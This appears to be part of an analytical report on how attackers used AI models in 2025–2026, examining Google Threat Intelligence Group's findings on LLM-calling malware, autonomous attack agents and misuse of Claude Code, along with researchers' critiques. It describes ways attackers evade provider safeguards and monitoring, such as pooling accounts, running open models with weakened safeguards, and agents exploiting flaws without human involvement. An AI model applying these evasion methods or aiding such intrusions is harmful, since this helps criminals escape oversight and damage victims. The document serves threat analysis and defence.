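Attackers have also prepared for bans. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report, one Chinese group tried to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that losing one matters little. Sellers of stolen access offer leading models at discounts of up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account, according to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese-language report on a September 2026 *Financial Times* interview with GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist. A ban still takes some of the attackers' time and money, but perhaps not much at those prices. GTIG recommended that providers analyse network data to detect the services that pool accounts.

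Google has no control over models that run elsewhere, such as the one that PROMPTSTEAL queried. When the November report came out, Billy Leonard of GTIG told Axios that Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but hackers who download an open model may be able to weaken that model's safeguards. By September 2026, GTIG had found a Chinese group, UNC6508, running open models on infrastructure it had broken into. Techzine says this was a way to avoid the monitoring of commercial APIs.

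As attackers move to their own models, Google will also lose a source of intelligence. It learned the address of TEMP.Zagros's server only because the group pasted a script containing it into Gemini when asking for help. Google would not have seen the script if the group had used a model on its own hardware. Tighter safeguards could speed up the move by giving attackers a reason to abandon commercial models. But these models still attract attackers, as the rising price of stolen accounts suggests.

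## How did security researchers receive the report, and has later evidence supported it?

Outside researchers who commented on the November 2025 report mostly accepted that GTIG had found the malware it described, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

### The objections

PROMPTFLUX, malware meant to use Gemini to keep rewriting its own code, drew the sharpest criticism. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, argued on LinkedIn that the malware has no method for evading antivirus software and simply asks Gemini to do it. He later redacted part of the post. O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, quotes a summary by Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security: "Gemini doesn't know how to evade AV. So in short, it doesn't work."

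To evade a particular antivirus product, a developer normally has to know what it detects or test versions until one gets through. PROMPTFLUX requested evasive code in general terms, and GTIG described no step in which the malware tested the reply, so Hutchins seems to be right on this point. His objection is weaker if the target is signature-based detection, which GTIG thought was likely. If a model renames and rearranges everything in a program, a signature for the old file may stop matching, and the model can do this without knowing anything about antivirus software. Products that monitor behaviour would be harder to evade.

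Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, told Ars Technica that the samples showed "painfully slow" progress. Chatbots had been available to attackers for about three years.

David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told O'Flaherty that the malware was not much harder to detect than other malware, and that its connection to Google could reveal it on a network where nobody uses Gemini. It also fails whenever the call to the model fails. Google had already disabled the Gemini keys, so Sancho thought the strategy was weak for future malware. However, he described all the samples as programs that use Gemini to change their own code, which is true only of PROMPTFLUX. Disabling Gemini keys did not stop PROMPTSTEAL, which used a Chinese model through Hugging Face.

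Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have "limited to no impact" on defenders for now. He noted that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Those rates are not very reassuring, because a large share of the scanners missed each one. The better reason not to worry about PROMPTLOCK is that it was a university prototype.

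Gee called the discoveries "pretty minor". He pointed out that someone can still put a huge company out of action for months by phoning its service desk and asking for a password reset, and he advised companies to get basics such as multi-factor authentication right first. That advice is sensible, but it would be equally so if the new malware worked perfectly.

GTIG's John Hultquist conceded part of the criticism. He told O'Flaherty that most of the work was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical", and that it would soon be practical. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout thought the report was the first to show AI operating inside the attack itself. That fairly describes PROMPTSTEAL, but Ukraine's CERT-UA had already reported the malware in July. Ferguson also said that the malware used a model to "mutate, plan and fetch fresh functions". This was overstated, because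 PROMPTFLUX's mutation was switched off and PROMPTSTEAL sent the same two requests every time.

### What the press got wrong

GTIG's report was mainly about malware that uses a model while it runs, and it did not claim that a model had written the five malware families it described. Ars Technica presented the five as AI-developed malware without operational impact, but GTIG had labelled three of them "observed in operations". Russia's APT28 had sent PROMPTSTEAL to Ukrainian government bodies, and QUIETVAULT had stolen credentials from real developers.

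Ars Technica also applied to malware a statement that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) made about information operations, that it "did not see evidence of successful automation or any breakthrough capabilities." GTIG did not say this about the malware, which it called nascent but a significant step.

Other headlines erred in the opposite direction and announced malware that rewrites itself. GTIG is partly to blame. Its key findings state in the present tense that tools such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL "obfuscate their own code to evade detection", and its overview table describes PROMPTFLUX's self-rewriting as a working feature. Readers learn only in the detailed analysis that the developer had disabled the function.

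Much of the argument was between people answering different questions. Ferguson was discussing novelty, while Gee, Kraemer and Sancho were mostly discussing the present danger. Their views are compatible, since PROMPTSTEAL could be new and a company could still be right to fix its password resets first. Beaumont and Hultquist, however, disagreed about how fast attackers were moving, which only later evidence could settle.

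### Unit 42's count

The largest count of AI-related malware comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 samples from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own analysis service. It then searched customers' computers for the same files and found 12. The company's software raised alerts for all 12, and Unit 42 reports that it blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

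Most of the remaining 97% were demonstrations, security teams' tests of their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Some samples directed ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw the money. Others were set to attack only the machine they ran on.

This is useful evidence about public malware collections, and it is relevant to GTIG's methods because GTIG found PROMPTFLUX on VirusTotal. New York University researchers uploaded PROMPTLOCK to the same site, so a new sample there may reflect researchers' interests more than criminals' activity.

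The study is a much weaker test of GTIG's claims about runtime LLM use because its data from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. GTIG first saw PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, and the Nx compromise that spread QUIETVAULT came in August. Although the study was published in August 2026, it therefore provides almost no evidence about the period after GTIG's discoveries.

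None of the 12 samples belongs to GTIG's five families. Most are builds of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think was partly written with an LLM. (Unit 42 counts seven builds in its text but lists eight, the number needed to reach 12.) The most widespread sample, a fake recipe application containing a backdoor, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 included another sample because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs. That may be true of FunkSec, but it can't be true of a program that gets its commands from a model during the attack.

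The method would also tend to miss the self-rewriting malware that worried GTIG. Unit 42 searched by hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, so it could find only exact copies of files already in its collection. If PROMPTFLUX had worked as its author intended, each rewritten version would have had a new hash.

The headline figures also come from one vendor's customers, who may be better protected than most organisations and are probably not typical of APT28's targets in Ukraine. Unit 42 gave no comparable figure for conventional malware. Most files on VirusTotal may never reach a Palo Alto Networks customer, in which case 3% would not be especially low.

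### GTIG's forecast, from February to September 2026

In November 2025, GTIG wrote that it was only starting to see malware use AI during attacks, but expected this to increase. GTIG's later reports are the most detailed record of what happened next, but they are not an independent check on its forecast.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported more experiments but said it had not seen AI-enabled malware cause any "revolutionary paradigm shifts", though it again forecast an increase. It had also seen a tool advertised as offering the capabilities of agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of a task without waiting for instructions, but no evidence that attackers were using such capabilities in the wild.

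The May report described a more serious case, in which well-known criminal groups were planning a mass attack using an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool if the attacker already had a valid username and password. GTIG warned the maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

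Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said it had high confidence that an AI model, probably not Gemini, had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence was mostly the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. GTIG argued that the developer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the program, and that models are good at noticing such errors while conventional scanners are not. This argument is plausible but circumstantial. SiliconANGLE later treated AI's role in creating the exploit as confirmed, which is stronger than GTIG's "we believe".

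The same report described two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers linked to Russia were using against Ukrainian organisations. Both hide their purpose among large amounts of harmless code that an LLM probably wrote. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Neither needs a model while running. GTIG listed them in a table of AI-assisted evasion next to PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, which call a model while running and which GTIG had seen only in development or testing. Of the four families in the table, the two in real use relied on the older method of having AI write code in advance.

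By September, GTIG was describing attacks that an AI agent largely ran. In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and built an attack system there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE, the system scanned for targets and collected credentials, and it fixed its own problems and switched between internet addresses without an operator. Its traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built the system and launched the large-scale theft in less than six hours. As Morris noted, the gain was mainly in efficiency, since automation replaced repetitive research and coding that people used to do by hand.

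### The November 2026 report

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its strongest claim so far. Investigators had found an exposed server running a system they called exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system combines several AI agents and watches for updates to widely used software. When an update appears, it compares the old and new code, works out which flaw the developer fixed, writes an exploit, and runs it against computers that don't yet have the update. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, but automating it leaves users less time to install the update before they are attacked.

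The server also held data from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells. The victims appeared to be French websites in media, entertainment and education. GTIG did not name a group or a state, but it inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian.

GTIG wrote that attackers had, for the first time, automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". Otto describes this as an attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. His description is broader than the sentence he quotes, which covers finding and exploiting flaws but not, for instance, choosing the targets or using the stolen data. Mancini's article for The Hill, *Google* (2026), reports that GTIG put the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several stages of an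 attack with at least one human operator involved. InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026) adds that GTIG expected fairly simple attacks with little or no human involvement within three months, and complex ones within six. GTIG had already reported automation of this kind, so it may have meant that such attacks would become common.

It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into. The stolen data show that the operators had victims, but some of the data could have come from the password-guessing scripts. Lazzaroni (2026) notes in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* that GTIG did not confirm that all the French targets had been compromised.

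The other evidence in the report is mixed. Attackers used CAIRN, an open-source agent framework, against an American aerospace organisation, and used a tool based on another framework, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes GTIG as saying that several groups used such frameworks for "discrete phases" of live intrusions, which is well short of a whole attack. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work and were probably written by AI.

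GTIG also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well be part of the reason for the rise, but the totals don't show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI. The count also excludes flaws that developers have already fixed, which are the kind exploit_agent targets.

Hultquist's comment was again more measured than the headlines. He told reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at greater scale. He also urged companies to adopt AI defence agents, which Google sells. On the day of the report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a product named Google AI Threat Defense.

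### Evidence from other companies

Google's commercial interest is a good reason to look for outside evidence, and some exists. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had interrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese state-backed group that had misused its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Lazzaroni, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions. GTIG's report from the same month contained nothing comparable, as its Gemini cases involved people asking a chatbot for help.

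In a separate investigation, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave orders over the messaging service Telegram to an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent looked for vulnerable targets, obtained exploits, and began attacks without human intervention. However, the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

ZeroHunt summarises research by the security company Sysdig on an agent that got further. After an attacker broke in through a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, an LLM agent read the output of each command and decided on the next. It copied a table of credentials from an internal database less than an hour after the attack began. Sysdig inferred the agent's role from observed behaviour, which is weaker evidence than Anthropic had from access to its own model's activity.

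These companies all have a commercial interest in the subject. Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Anthropic sells the model that attackers misused. But they worked on different incidents with different data, and they agree with Google that agents now do a substantial part of the work in some real intrusions. Only Google's evidence supports the claim that an attack has run without any human involvement.

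### Runtime malware or agents?

GTIG's forecast was right about the general direction, as attackers handed more of their work to AI during 2026, and did so much faster than "painfully slow" would suggest. But the forecast was about malware that calls a model from the victim's machine, and most of the important cases since have worked differently.

| Case | GTIG's report | Where attackers used AI | Evidence of real use |
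| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | In malware on the victim's computer | Sent to Ukrainian government bodies |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | In malware on the victim's computer | None beyond testing |
| Two-factor bypass | May 2026 | Before the attack, to develop the exploit | Attack planned, possibly prevented |
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | May 2026 | Before the attack, to write decoy code | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
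| PROMPTSPY | May 2026 | In malware on the victim's phone | Extent unknown |
| Credential theft | September 2026 | In an agent on a hacked organisation's cloud systems | Large-scale theft |
| exploit_agent | November 2026 | In an agent on a separate server | Victims' data on the server |

Later evidence supports Beaumont's judgement fairly well on the narrower claim about malware that uses AI while running. HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY show that developers kept trying to build such malware, but GTIG has not documented a large campaign with either.

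Attackers have practical reasons to prefer an agent outside the target's network. The agent can check whether a command worked and try again, whereas PROMPTSTEAL ran whatever the model returned. The attacker doesn't have to send a key and prompts to every victim, where a defender could find them. Defenders also lose Sancho's telltale sign, because the victim's network carries no calls to a model.

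The agents do leave other traces. Otto writes that they give up stealth to work faster, and a defender may notice a burst of failed attempts without knowing that AI is behind them. In one case Lazzaroni describes, an agent platform called ARTEX produced 27 events in 23 seconds while testing permissions in an Amazon cloud account. But finding the agent itself is harder. GTIG could examine exploit_agent because its operators had left a server exposed, and more careful operators may be running similar systems that nobody has found.
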